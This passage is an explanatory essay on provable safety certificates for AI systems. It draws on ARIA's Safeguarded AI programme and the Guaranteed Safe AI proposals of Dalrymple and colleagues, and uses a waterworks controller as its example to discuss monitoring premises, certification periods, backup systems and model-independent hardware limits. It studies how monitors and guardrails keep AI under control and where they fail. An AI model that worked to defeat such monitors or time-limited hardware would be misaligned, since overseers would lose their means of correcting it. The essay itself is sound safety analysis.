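In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 update to ARIA's programme plan, Nora Ammann reported that the agency had moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. She thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity and is due to end in 2027. An earlier US military research programme had shown that verified software components could withstand sustained attacks by testers, even in a manned helicopter.

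Ammann attributes the changes to rapid AI progress and political prospects, so they don't refute the case for certificates. She chose cybersecurity because she saw an urgent need and good technical opportunities there. Designers in that field can also describe much of the system exactly, which makes some of a certificate's premises easier to support. Hatfield-Dodds largely approves of using AI to develop verified software, but he doesn't consider it a substitute for other AI safety work.

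Ammann expects trust to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions" as AI systems take over the search for proofs, so she wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. A faster proof search would let the engineer certify more systems but leave her with more premises to check.

### Stating and monitoring the premises

The simplest precaution is to include the premises in the certificate, along with the observations that would refute them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that developers in other safety-critical industries have to state the assumptions behind their risk estimates so that regulators can challenge them. At the waterworks, a certificate that mentioned the daily hand tests would give managers a reason to continue them. But the engineer can list only the premises she has noticed, and she might not think of the lead pipes.

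The engineer can also monitor some premises while the system runs, using the kind of running test that can reject a credal set. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend checking whether new observations fit the world model, as does Ammann. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but the engineer's is conditional, and monitoring can warn her when its conditions no longer hold.

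Monitoring cannot check every premise. A chlorine sensor will not detect lead, and if it is stuck, it will show a normal reading whatever the chlorine level. Data from the plant also cannot show that the engineer chose a poor definition of harm. Complaints from residents might, but they would usually come after the harm had begun.

Another precaution is to certify the system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. This leaves the model fewer chances to go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has at most a 0.0001 chance of being wrong on any day, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least 0.964 over a year and 0.997 over thirty days.

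A shorter certification period helps if problems tend to develop gradually and the next check can find them. But if the check uses the same mistaken model, the engineer will renew the certificate every month without finding the problem.

### Time to act and a safe action

When a monitor raises an alarm, the system needs a safer action to take and enough time to take it. Suppose treated water takes two hours to reach the first customer. If a sensor detects a fault after 30 minutes and staff need another 20 to close the outlet valve, they have more than an hour to spare. A laboratory test for bacteria may take a day, so an alarm that relied on it would come after people had drunk the water.

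Closing the valve is also safe only for a while. If a reservoir holds six hours of water, the town has that long to find another supply. After that, hospitals and fire crews run short, and falling pressure can draw dirty water into the pipes. In the experiment with the exploding machine, the episode ended when the guardrail rejected every action, so the agent lost some reward but came to no harm. A waterworks that stays shut will eventually harm the people it supplies.

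False alarms can therefore be dangerous too. A monitor with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each day would close the valve three or four times a year. If each closure had a 0.001 chance of causing harm, false alarms would add about 0.0037 to the yearly probability of harm, more than three times the figure the engineer certified.

Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars, whose controllers cannot safely shut down on a busy road. They propose a backup system that can bring the car to a safe state. It would have to meet a smaller set of core safety requirements under weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The monitor is also meant to predict when the main model's assumptions will fail, so the backup can take over in time. Ammann envisages certifying the main controller, monitor and backup together, which would at least bring the premises about time and a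 safe action into the proof.

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the waterworks model fails in a way that would cause harm. If the monitor gives a timely warning in 90 per cent of these cases, and the backup then prevents harm 95 per cent of the time, the remaining probability is

$$0.02 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.05) = 0.0029.$$

This is about a seventh of the risk without a monitor, so the protection is well worth having. But the estimate holds only if the 90 and 95 per cent figures apply when the main model has already failed, which is when the engineer knows least about the plant. A flood that contaminates the water supply might also cut the power to the sensor and the valve.

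If a single action can cause irreversible damage, a monitor that waits for the result will detect the problem too late. A guardrail would have to block the action beforehand, using a prediction of harm from the model whose accuracy is in doubt.

### Safeguards that do not share the model

The engineer can reduce her dependence on the model by adding safeguards that work even if it is wrong. For example, she could install a dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous amount of chlorine, whatever the controller's output. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI hardware that stops working after a set time or outside a given area, which doesn't require predicting what the AI will do.

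Such safeguards are usually narrow. The small pump prevents an overdose but not an underdose, and a time limit doesn't prevent harm before it expires. These safeguards also rest on assumptions. The pump is safe only if the chlorine solution has the expected strength. If a supplier delivers a solution three times as strong, the pump's limit may fail at the same time as the controller's model. The engineer would then need another safeguard that doesn't depend on the delivery, such as a sensor further down the pipe with its own power supply.
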